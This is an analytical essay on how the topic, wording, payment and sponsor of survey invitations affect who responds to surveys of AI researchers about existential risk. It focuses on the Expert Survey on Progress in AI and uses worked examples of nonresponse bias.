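# How topic, wording, length and sponsor affect who answers surveys on AI risk

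## How people decide whether to answer a survey

Surveys of AI researchers ask what they expect of AI, including how likely they think it is that advanced AI will lead to a catastrophe such as human extinction. The organisers draw up a list of researchers, invite everyone on it and publish averages of the answers. Most of the people invited never answer. Each person chooses whether to answer, and that choice may be related to what they think about the danger. Survey researchers call this self-selection. It can cause nonresponse bias, the difference between the survey's result and the result the organisers would have got if everyone invited had answered.

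The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the most important case here. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the group contacted researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and offered to pay them to take part. Two grantmakers, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded the project. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted.

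One question asked respondents to suppose that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median answer of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The 58% matters as much as the median, because the median would fall below 5% if fewer than half of respondents answered 5% or more.

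Grace and colleagues conclude from these figures that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community", although most of the researchers they invited did not respond. They acknowledge that participation bias could skew the results, and report that they looked for it and found nothing large. They also point out that 15% is an ordinary response rate. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median of 26%, and implied a rate of about 10% for surveys that, like theirs, invited over 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of the fieldwork, but an ordinary response rate doesn't show how well the respondents represent the field, which depends on why they answered.

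### Leverage and salience

The survey methodologists Groves and Couper observed in 1998 that people who receive the same request differ in which parts of it they treat as relevant, and that skilled interviewers use this by stressing whatever they think a particular person will like. Groves, Singer and Corning built a general account on these differences in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000).

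A survey request has many features, including its subject, sponsor and length, and perhaps a payment and a promise of confidentiality. In leverage-salience theory, a feature's leverage is how strongly it would push a person towards or away from answering. This differs from person to person. Twenty dollars may be enough to persuade a doctoral student but make no difference to a research director, and a government sponsor may reassure one person and put off another. A feature affects the decision only if the person notices it, which depends a good deal on its salience, meaning how prominent it is in the invitation. Many people who would notice a payment in the subject line will miss it in the fourth paragraph. The person's decision depends on the combined effect of the features they notice.

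A rough model of this decision multiplies each feature's leverage (positive or negative) by its salience (zero if the invitation leaves it out, one if no reader could miss it) and adds up the products. The person answers if the total is above zero, though nobody actually does this arithmetic. Whoever writes the invitation can't change how much leverage a feature has for a given person, but largely controls its salience. A change of wording that wins some people over may lose others, and the response rate shows only the net effect.

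Groves, Singer and Corning illustrated the theory with two motives, civic duty and money. A cash incentive made people more likely to cooperate, but it made less difference where involvement in the community was already a likely reason to take part. The theory can explain this because it adds a person's motives together. If civic duty is enough to persuade someone, money can't change their decision, but a person without that motive may need the money. Groves, Singer and Corning offered this as one example of a combined effect and said they had only weak indicators of both leverage and salience. Finding the pattern despite those weak indicators supports the theory, but it is little guide to how large such effects are elsewhere.

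In this example, cash also affects who ends up in the sample. Civic-minded people are overrepresented without it, and less so when it is offered. This difference would matter for a survey about volunteering, but might not for one about television sets.

A survey's topic can motivate people to answer, as civic duty can, and its effect may be considerable. In *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys*, Boyle, Berman and colleagues (2019) asked 1,937 adults on a national mobile panel how important it would be for them to take part in government surveys on each of seven topics. They then asked how likely these people would be to answer a survey on a topic they had rated important, and on one they had rated unimportant. Among those asked about a "very important" topic, 47% said they would definitely answer, compared with 10% for a "somewhat important" topic and 5% for a "not too important"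 one. Of the 102 people asked about a topic they had rated "not at all important", 51% said they definitely would not answer.

People overstate such intentions, so Boyle and colleagues applied a rule of thumb from market research, counting 90% of the "definitely" answers and 45% of the "probably" answers. This gave expected response rates of 58% for a very important topic and 10% for one of no importance. These rates should not be taken literally, because the requests were hypothetical and the people asked had already joined a survey panel. The large gap between them is more credible, and older evidence from actual mail surveys is consistent with it. Boyle and colleagues cite Heberlein and Baumgartner's 1978 meta-analysis of 98 studies, in which the number of contacts and the topic's salience (how much it matters to the respondent, called leverage here) together explained 51% of the variation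 in final response rates. Experiments that vary the topic of a real request are better evidence than either the hypothetical requests or the meta-analysis.

### Benefits and costs

Singer, who developed leverage-saliency theory with two co-authors, later proposed a broader account in *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* (2011). She began with people's own explanations. Interviewers on a national telephone survey described a hypothetical further survey, asked people whether they would be willing to take part, and then asked why or why not. Those who were willing mentioned wanting to be heard, wanting to help the research, interest in the topic, or the payment. Those who were not said that they weren't interested, that the survey was too long, that they had too little time, or that the questions would intrude on their privacy. Her theory is that people take part when they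 judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. They may judge carefully or in a second, and they may rely on bad information.

Singer grants that this resembles leverage-saliency theory, but she insists that answering always takes something from the respondent, if only time, so some benefit has to make up for it. Removing a reason to refuse does not give people a reason to accept. In a 2008 web study she ran with Couper and others, fewer than 1% of the sample mentioned confidentiality or anonymity as a reason to take part, while many more mentioned privacy as a reason to refuse. Perceived benefits, to oneself or to others, explained by far the largest share of the differences in willingness.

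A neutral invitation names a broad subject, such as the future of AI, and does not mention risk. Leaving out risk removes one reason for a researcher who dislikes talk of extinction to delete the invitation, but it also removes a reason for a worried researcher to open it. Both then need another reason to respond, which has to come from the payment, curiosity about the field or a sense of professional duty.

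Singer also describes experiments, run with Hippler and Schwarz and published in 1992, in which the researchers invited students to take part in a harmless-sounding "Survey of Student Life". Students received no promise of confidentiality, a one-sentence promise, or an elaborate promise and a copy of the German data protection law. Those who got the elaborate promise were less willing to take part. In one of the experiments, the researchers also asked what sort of questions the students expected, and those with the elaborate promise were more likely to expect threatening and personal ones. Leaving a subject out of an invitation therefore makes it less salient but may not keep it out of recipients' minds, since they can infer it from whatever else they see.

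The main limit of the evidence for the theory, as Singer acknowledges, is that no experiment at the time had shown that people take part only when perceived benefits exceed perceived costs. Much of her evidence is people's stated willingness to join imaginary surveys. In one study, the respondents had nearly finished a telephone interview, so they had already agreed to one survey. Her measures of risk and benefit, together with age, education and sex, accounted for 18% of the variation in their willingness. Unless somebody measures the benefits and costs before the decision, the theory also fits every outcome, because it implies that anyone who took part judged the benefits greater.

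Both theories can be applied to a survey like ESPAI. Leverage-saliency theory grew out of work with interviewers, who can adapt the request to each person. A written invitation is the same for everyone who gets that version, so salience is roughly constant across the list, and differences in who answers come mostly from differences in leverage.

### Two researchers and two invitations

Suppose two researchers receive the same request. The first is concerned about AI risk and would be glad to have that concern counted. The second dismisses it, thinks talk of extinction embarrasses the field, and would rather not contribute to another headline. The second is also a doctoral student who would welcome the payment. The leverages below are invented. The subject of AI risk has a salience of zero in the neutral invitation and one in the other, while payment and time have a salience of one in both.

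| | Concerned researcher | Dismissive researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage of AI risk as the subject | +4 | −2 |
| Leverage of the payment | +2 | +4 |
| Leverage of the time required | −3 | −3 |
| Total with the neutral invitation | −1 (does not answer) | +1 (answers) |
| Total with the invitation that stresses risk | +3 (answers) | −1 (does not answer) |

Making the subject more prominent makes the concerned researcher more likely to answer and the dismissive one less likely, and in this example it changes both decisions. One of the two researchers answers in either case, so an organiser who looked only at the response rate would miss that the respondent is now the concerned researcher instead of the dismissive one.

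If the organiser doubles the payment, and its leverage doubles too, the totals with the risk-stressing invitation become +5 and +3, so both researchers answer. If the organiser offers no payment, the totals become +1 and −5, so only the concerned researcher answers. In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Presser and Dipko also used the theory to predict that people interested in a topic would cooperate more readily than others, and that money would narrow the gap.

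The signs in the table are assumptions, however. Another dismissive researcher might be eager to tell the survey's organisers that they are wrong, and the subject would have a leverage of +4 for that person too. Opinion and leverage can be correlated without one determining the other, and only data on real AI researchers can show how strong the correlation is.

### From participation to bias

Whether a person answers does not depend only on whether the total is above or below zero. A deadline, a full inbox or a spam filter can also determine the outcome on the day. It is therefore better to give each person a response propensity, the probability of answering a given request, which rises with the total.

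Here *p* is a person's response propensity and *y* is the answer the person would give. The answer can be a percentage, or it can be coded as 1 if the person would put the chance of the extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 0 otherwise. With the 1-or-0 coding, the mean of *y* is the share of people who would answer "at least 5%".

People with a high *p* turn up more often among the respondents, in proportion to *p*. So the result that the organisers can expect is the mean of *p* × *y* divided by the mean of *p*. The covariance of *p* and *y* is, by definition, the mean of *p* × *y* minus the product of the two separate means. It is positive if the people who would give high answers are also the likelier ones to respond. Putting this into the expected result and subtracting the true mean of *y* leaves:

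**nonresponse bias ≈ covariance of *p* and *y* ÷ mean of *p***

The sign is "approximately equal" because the number of respondents varies a little by chance, which hardly matters with thousands of them.

Suppose a survey invites 20,000 researchers, half of whom would answer "at least 5%". If 18% of that half respond and 12% of the other half do, the organisers get 1,800 answers from the first half and 1,200 from the second, 3,000 in all, for a response rate of 15%. They report that 60% of researchers gave at least 5%, when the true share is 50%. In the formula, the mean of *p* × *y* is 0.09 and the product of the means is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the covariance is 0.015. Dividing this by the mean response rate, 0.15, gives a bias of 0.10, or ten percentage points.

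The bias is as large as it is because the six-point gap between 18% and 12%, though modest, is large relative to the mean propensity of 15%. Most people in both halves ignore the invitation, and nobody in the example is especially eager to respond.

According to the formula, a higher response rate fixes the problem only under certain conditions, as a few variations on the example show.

| Change to the request | Propensity of the "at least 5%" half | Propensity of the other half | Response rate | Reported share | Bias in points |
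|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 12% | 15% | 60% | +10 |
| Stressing risk attracts the first half only | 30% | 12% | 21% | 71% | +21 |
| A payment adds six points to both halves | 24% | 18% | 21% | 57% | +7 |
| Reminders double both propensities | 36% | 24% | 30% | 60% | +10 |
| A payment brings the second half up to the first | 18% | 18% | 18% | 50% | 0 |

Stressing risk and paying everyone both produce a response rate of 21%, but the bias is 21 points when risk is stressed and 7 points when everyone is paid. The bias is the covariance divided by the mean propensity. When the subject attracts only people who would give high answers, the mean propensity rises by two fifths while the covariance triples, so the bias roughly doubles. The payment in the third row raises the mean propensity without changing the covariance, so the bias falls. Reminders that double both propensities also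 double the covariance, so twice as many people answer but the bias stays the same. If stressing risk also put off half of the dismissive respondents, as the two-researcher example would suggest, the propensities would be 30% for people who would give high answers and 6% for dismissive people. The response rate would still rise, from 15% to 18%, and the reported share would be 83%.

Nonresponse distorts results when the features that decide participation are related to the answers. Groves, Singer and Corning similarly say that serious error follows when people give a feature different leverages and also differ on what the survey measures. Lack of time may be unrelated to the answers. Senior researchers may be busier than junior ones, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability ESPAI respondents gave to the extremely bad outcome. If senior researchers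 stay away only because they are busy, the reported figure hardly changes. The survey's topic is much more likely to be related to the answers. Groves, Presser and Dipko take leverage-saliency theory to imply that when the topic is a factor in the decision to participate, noncooperation will cause nonresponse error.

A survey that mostly attracts people with strong views can still estimate some shares fairly accurately. If people who are very worried and people who are very dismissive both answer eagerly, while those with moderate views and little interest stay away, the covariance between willingness to respond and answering "at least 5%" can be close to zero. The survey would then get the share giving that answer about right, but would make opinion in the field look more polarised than it is. Bias can also differ between questions, so the same respondents can give a distorted picture of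 opinion on extinction and an accurate one of opinion on when machines will fold laundry.

Survey organisers cannot calculate the covariance between people's likelihood of responding and their answers from the completed surveys alone, because it also depends on how nonrespondents would have answered. They do control how prominently the invitation mentions the subject.

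## The case for inviting researchers to a survey on "the future of AI"

The organisers of ESPAI deliberately leave risk out of the invitation. Someone who reads only that the survey is about the future of AI can't tell that it will ask about human extinction, so their opinion on extinction can't affect whether they open it. Grace and colleagues say in their methods appendix that they described the survey vaguely in their emails "to avoid participation bias".

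Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, gives a much fuller defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology. She accepts that some nonresponse bias is hard to eliminate, but disputes that it is large enough to produce the headline result, a median of at least 5% for extinction or something similarly bad.

Grace distinguishes people who never take part in a survey from those who start but skip questions or leave. She sets the second group aside because nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it, and she relies mainly on the vague invitation to deal with the first. She also argues that if many researchers disliked questions about extinction enough to avoid a survey containing them, some who started without knowing about those questions should have quit on reaching them, and few did.

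This is a reasonable inference if recipients really were unaware of the subject. If the researchers who most dislike it had recognised the survey and deleted the email, hardly anyone would have been left to quit partway through, and the completion figures would look just as good. Respondents who had already started also stood to lose a $50 payment by quitting. So the low dropout rate supports the claim that few people mind the questions only if the vague invitation hid the subject, and it can't also be used to prove that it did.

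### A fixed list, a payment and a broad subject

AI Impacts combines vague wording with a fixed list of invitees. It emails each researcher individually, with a private link, and invites everyone it can reach who published at the chosen venues. People who care about a survey's subject can pass an open link to others who care, however bland the original message was. Grace reports that people working on AI safety often know about ESPAI and are enthusiastic about it, and that a handful wrote to check that colleagues with an interest in safety had received an invitation. That enthusiasm may raise the response rate among safety researchers on the fixed list, but it can't add more of them to it.

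The organisers then have to give people some other reason to answer. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. They also announced the survey in advance and sent most recipients four reminders in a week.

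Two recent surveys illustrate what the organisers want to avoid, although neither is an experiment. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited members of the American public through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, under the title "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". Its participants were unusually familiar with generative AI. The researchers suspect that the title attracted such people, and suggest that future studies leave generative AI out of the recruitment material. But they note that Prolific's users know more about technology than the general public does, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the title. People who are familiar with generative AI also may not be more worried about it.

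*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the other, more extreme case, a poll of the audience at a Harvard event that was openly about existential risk from AI. The poll adapted a question from the 2023 ESPAI on the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The AI researchers in ESPAI gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

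Much of that gap must have other causes. The audience was a different population, answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw a slightly different question. Attending an evening on existential risk also takes far more interest than opening an email about it. The poll is weak evidence about what would happen if ESPAI's invitation mentioned extinction, but it shows how much people who gather because of a subject can differ from people drawn from a publication list.

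A neutral invitation does not prevent selection that has other causes, as Grace says. In 2023, women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. She considers the effect small because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. Even if women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (a large, invented figure), their underrepresentation would raise the share of respondents giving that answer by less than one point. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, at 84% of the overall rate, but their median estimates of extinction or disempowerment were higher, so their underrepresentation would have made the field look less worried than it is.

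### How the invitation changed between 2016 and 2024

The first invitation, sent in 2016, disclosed the least. The organisers wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and mentioned neither the survey's content nor its goals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports 352 responses, from 21% of the researchers contacted.

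In 2022 the survey went to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because the organisers were sharing the collected addresses with another survey. Grace sent the invitations in small batches and adjusted the message as she went. She tried different logos and affiliations, which tested the sponsor's name more than the subject, and changed other elements at the same time. She was trying to raise the response rate, and says this was not a careful experiment. The final rate was 17%.

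By 2023 the invitation did name a subject, "the future of AI progress". Grace and colleagues reproduce a typical letter in their appendix. It included some authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds of the survey. The organisers offered $50 or an equivalent gift to charity, warned that people in some countries could choose only the charitable gift, and said they would anonymise the results.

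An invitation to a survey on "the future of AI" names the general subject without mentioning the question about extinction. Busy researchers have little reason to open a survey with no stated subject, and an honest description of the general area makes the request look less like spam. But the subject will still appeal to some researchers more than others. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within twenty years will probably find it more interesting than someone who expects AI tools to improve gradually, and those expectations may be related to opinions on risk.

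The links in the invitations could have revealed that the survey asked about extinction, but Grace argues that the linked pages didn't feature it prominently. The 2022 invitation linked to the 2016 paper's entry on Google Scholar, which doesn't mention extinction at all. The 2023 invitation linked to the paper's abstract, which deals entirely with when machines will reach various levels of performance, and to a page on the 2022 results, which doesn't mention extinction until some way down. Few people deciding whether to answer an email will read that far into a results page, so Grace's defence is plausible for these rounds.

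The wording "the future of AI" will be harder to use again. The report on the 2024 round is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. If a future invitation links to that report, recipients will learn from the title that the survey concerns safety and that its organisers consider the results alarming. The organisers could leave the link out, but recipients would then lose an easy way to check that the request is genuine.

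The organisers ran the 2024 round in December and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. They received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. They also gave recipients who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Twelve of the many thousands who declined used it. Two of the twelve said they declined partly to prevent what they expected such research to lead to. One expected advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other expected attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems.

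The fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% slightly overstates the change if the 2024 figure counts every address the organisers wrote to, because the 15% for 2023 is a share of only the 18,459 addresses that worked. As a share of all 20,066 addresses, the 2023 rate was just under 14%. The rate still dropped noticeably, and in the same period the median answer to the general question on extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%.

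We can't tell from the response rate whether the two are connected. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that half of all researchers would give at least 5%, and that 18% of that half respond, compared with 12% of the other half. The overall response rate is then 15%, and the reported share is 60%. If the two groups' rates fall to 12% and 8%, the overall rate falls to 10% and the reported share stays at 60%. If they fall to 14% and 6% instead, the overall rate is also 10%, but the reported share rises to 70%. Researchers may also have become more worried between late 2023 and late 2024.

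### Other surveys and their response rates

Comparing ESPAI with other surveys of AI experts might show whether neutral wording greatly raises or lowers the number of respondents. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest match, a 2024 survey that asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues whether AI systems could come to have experiences of their own. The survey described its topic to recipients only as AI, paid $50, and had a response rate of 6.2%.

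At the other extreme, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues chose 92 experts on AGI safety and governance for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They told the experts openly what the survey was about, and 51 answered.

Three other surveys had response rates between these two or close to the lower one. Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019, and 524 of the 2,652 people they invited took part (20%). Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had a response rate of 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) recruited AI researchers by methods that AI Impacts describes as similar to its own, and had a response rate of 4%. A dash in the table means the wording is unconfirmed.

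| Survey | People invited | Topic given to recipients | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at two AI conferences | None | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | — | 20% |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 92 chosen experts on AGI safety and governance | AGI safety and governance | 55.4% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | "The future of AI progress" | 15% |
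| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | AI | 6.2% |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | — | 10% |
| Field, 2025 | AI experts | — | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | AI researchers chosen by the organisers | — | 4% |

The table shows a response rate three or four times as high when the invitation named the subject, but the difference in who was invited could easily account for all of it. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people chosen for their work on the subject, so nearly all of them had a professional reason to care about it. The same invitation sent to 20,000 people who had published machine learning papers would mostly reach people with no such reason.

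The 2023 ESPAI and the survey by Dreksler and colleagues make a more useful comparison because their invitations were the most similar. Both offered $50 to authors at leading venues and described the subject in a few broad words, yet the ESPAI had more than twice the response rate. Something other than the payment and the general approach must explain the difference, and the number of reminders is a good candidate. In the 2022 ESPAI, 8–9% of recipients had responded before the reminders went out, and the usual final rate is about 17%. If reminders alone can double a response rate, a difference of a few points between two surveys can't be attributed to their wording.

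The size of the list matters too. AI Impacts says that O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI, or about 4,250 people. At a response rate of 4%, they must have invited roughly 100,000. A longer list probably contains more old addresses and more people with a weak connection to the field. AI Impacts treats the 4% as a sign that its own survey is stronger. That is fair as a comparison of fieldwork, but it doesn't show which invitation produced the less biased sample.

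Organisers also calculate response rates differently. Some divide responses by the number of emails sent, and others by the number delivered. Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguists in 2022 and had 327 participants from a target population of 6,323, or 5%, but that population includes people who may never have seen a request.

Even with all of this held equal, the response rate would not reveal the bias. A better test is to randomly assign different invitations to people on the same list and compare the respondents' opinions.

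### Whether a vague invitation respects consent

Neutral wording raises an ethical problem. The organisers leave risk out of the invitation because they think mentioning it would lead some people to refuse. To those people, this can look like getting their agreement by withholding the fact that would have changed their decision.

Codes of research ethics give this objection some support. Under the American Psychological Association's code, researchers who seek consent have to tell participants the purpose of the study, how long it will take, and that they may decline or withdraw. They also have to disclose foreseeable factors that could affect a person's willingness to take part. Read broadly, that duty covers anything that strongly affects the decision, including the subject of a survey. But the code's examples are risks, discomfort and adverse effects, which suggest a narrower duty to disclose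 possible harm to the participant, and a question about the probability of extinction is unlikely to harm a machine learning researcher. The code also lets researchers skip consent for some anonymous questionnaires that put nobody at risk.

The Common Rule, the US federal rules on research with human subjects, likewise lists an explanation of the study's purposes as a basic element of consent, and it exempts many surveys from the full requirements. Neither document requires researchers to list a survey's sensitive questions in the first email. Researchers have to inform people as part of getting their consent, which must come before they take part in the survey but not before they open an email.

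Defenders of the neutral invitation can reply that the organisers leave the subject out of the invitation but disclose it before recipients decide whether to take part. A recipient who follows the link reaches a first page that describes the survey more fully, and can close it without answering anything. An outside body, the ethics committee of the University of Bonn, also approved the project. This is evidence that the procedure falls within ordinary practice, though it doesn't establish that the committee considered this particular objection.

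Moving the disclosure to the first page also has a statistical advantage. The organisers can't distinguish people who refuse because of something in an email from people who never read it, but they can count those who leave after opening the survey. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering a question, so at most 492 can have refused at that point because of what they saw. Moving the disclosure also weakens the original argument a little, because a first page that is frank about risk lets opinions on risk once again influence who takes part. The more fully the organisers inform people before the first question, the more they depend on few of them leaving.

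The reply also works only if the vague description is true. Grace and colleagues say that the questions covered the timing of AI progress, its future impact, and AI safety. "The future of AI progress" describes the first of these exactly and the second loosely, and gives little hint of the third. The description is incomplete, as most survey invitations are. Telling recipients that the survey was only about technical milestones would have been deception, which the psychologists' code permits only when the value of the study justifies it and no honest method would work.

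Adding a long explanation to the email could also affect who responds. In the student experiments Singer described, an elaborate promise of confidentiality led people to expect threatening questions and made them less willing to take part. A paragraph about sensitive content could similarly put off researchers who wouldn't have minded the content itself.

Freedom to leave is the weaker part of the reply. A respondent who reaches an unwelcome question after ten minutes may not want to waste that time or give up the $50. Leaving also doesn't withdraw the answers already given, since the 2,778 respondents in 2023 include everyone who answered at least one question. This hardly matters for most people, but it matters more for researchers like the two who used the 2024 link to object to the consequences of such research. Their complaint was about how others would use the results, and a person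 can have that complaint without finding any single question upsetting. The organisers could address it by telling respondents on the last page how they intend to publish the answers on extinction, and offering to delete the answers of anyone who objects. They would still pay the people who objected, and would learn how many there were.

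## The case that opinions on AI risk still decide who answers

Even when a neutral invitation leaves out the word "extinction", recipients react to whatever else they know or guess about the survey. Critics argue that opinions on risk still affect who answers, through two mechanisms. The first is that concerned researchers answer unusually often, because they want their concern counted or because they are more interested in the future of AI than their colleagues are. The second is that dismissive researchers stay away, because the subject bores them or because they think the questions are loaded.

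Attraction to the subject and avoidance of it can produce identical survey results. In the earlier worked example, 18% of the researchers who would give "at least 5%" responded, compared with 12% of the rest. The normal response rate might be 12%, with concern raising it to 18% for some people, or it might be 18%, with distaste for the subject lowering it to 12% for others.

People drawn to a survey by its subject are in the data, so the organisers can ask respondents how interested they are in it and recalculate the results without the most interested. They can't do the same for people who stay away, because they have no answers from them. Evidence of avoidance is therefore bound to be scarce, and that scarcity is only a weak reason to think avoidance is rare.

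### Who is keen to answer

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher and journalist, criticized the 2022 ESPAI in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* (2023). She objected to the claim, repeated in a popular video and in newspaper opinion pieces, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Only 738 people, 17% of those contacted, had responded to the survey. Of these, 149 answered the general question on extinction or disempowerment, and 162 answered a version about humans failing to control AI. Only 81 people put the probability at 10% or higher, and she thought it quite a stretch to present them as half of all AI researchers.

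The small counts are a weaker objection than they seem because each question went to a randomly chosen part of the sample, which AI Impacts says let the organisers ask more questions. Eighty-one is half of 162, and the share in a random group of 162 should be within about eight percentage points of the share among all 738 respondents. It is harder to infer the views of the 83% who never responded from those of the 738 who did. Weiss-Blatt's evidence on this point is that many of the survey's staff and funders have ties to organisations worried about extinction. Those ties could affect who answers only if recipients knew about them, and she offers no evidence that they did.

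Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the 2023 round. She told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She expects such surveys to attract people who get little email or are "keen to have their voices heard", and so more junior people.

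A skew towards junior researchers does little harm here by itself, since seniority made little difference to the probability that ESPAI respondents gave to the extremely bad outcome. Keenness to answer could matter more. Singer's interviewees gave the wish to be heard as one reason for taking part in surveys, and a researcher who has worried about extinction for years has more to say than one with no particular view. But so does a researcher who has spent years arguing that the worry is nonsense. If both are equally keen, their answers may roughly cancel out. Mitchell's stated concern is that the answers will contain less wisdom, and she doesn't say which side she expects to be keener.

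She also complains that the organisers leave out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Researchers who publish only at those conferences were never invited, so this gap needs a different remedy from self-selection, and rewording the invitation email can't fix it. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 round probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues used to find invitees.

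An older survey provides better evidence that more concerned groups can also be more willing to answer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, run in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

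| Group | Invited | Responded | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence and its impacts | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

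The lower a group's response rate in the table, the lower its mean probability. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the respondents. Members of the Greek association made up nearly half of the people invited but only 15% of the respondents. Weighting the four group means by number of respondents gives an average of about 17%, close to the 18% that Müller and Bostrom report for all respondents together. Weighting them by number of people invited gives about 12%.

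Concern about catastrophe may not have caused the difference in response rates. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was writing to them, and participants in the conferences on general intelligence had also heard about the poll in person. The Greek researchers got a message through a mailing list. Whatever the cause, nonresponse bias arises when people who answer more readily also give different answers. Here they did, which raised the combined figure by about five points. Müller and Bostrom published the groups' results separately, so a reader can correct for this part of the distortion. ESPAI draws on a single list of authors, which avoids mixing such different populations, but if that list contains similar groups, they are not labelled, so a reader can't make the same correction.

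*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may instead contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This is compatible with the critics' complaint, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful can expect great benefits and also see a real chance of disaster. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A survey that attracts people who expect AI to become extremely powerful could therefore overstate both how hopeful and how fearful the field is.

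### Who stays away

In online discussions of the 2023 results, readers argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk and so may not have opened the survey. The email didn't mention risk, so this argument holds only if unconcerned researchers also care less about the future of AI in general, or if they recognised the survey. The premise needs support too, because people who believe that most researchers are unconcerned have usually got this impression from colleagues, who are also a small and self-selected sample. Still, 85% of the people contacted didn't respond, and the organisers can't rule out that many of them were unconcerned.

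Some researchers are on record as objecting to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people on the 2023 list. He told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answers given on that assumption could support alarming conclusions. He said the questions had been like this in previous years, so he evidently already knew what the survey was about, even if the email was vague.

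Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had similar objections but took part. He later regretted it, and told the magazine that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would come about. In the organisers' favour, his answers are in the 2023 data, so they did get answers from at least one person who rejects the framing. But a respondent who regrets taking part may well delete the next invitation. With each round, more researchers learn what the questions are, either from the survey itself or from its publicity. AI Impacts notes that expanding from two venues to six in 2023 reduced the share of recipients who might have seen the survey before. The 2024 round used the same six venues, so that share was probably higher.

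The clearest refusal on record predates all of these and came from Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*. Müller and Bostrom polled participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where he had been a keynote speaker. He told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and let them publish his reply. He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided because AI research had failed so far, and that even writing such a questionnaire showed bias and wasted time.

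Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this by taking the reverse of AI Impacts' approach. Their letter to the most-cited authors asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", which gave sceptics a reason to take part. But the same letter announced that the results would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and a sceptic could see from the title roughly what the answers would be used for. Some sceptics still responded. When asked when such machines would be 90% likely to exist, 28 respondents (16.5%) chose "never".

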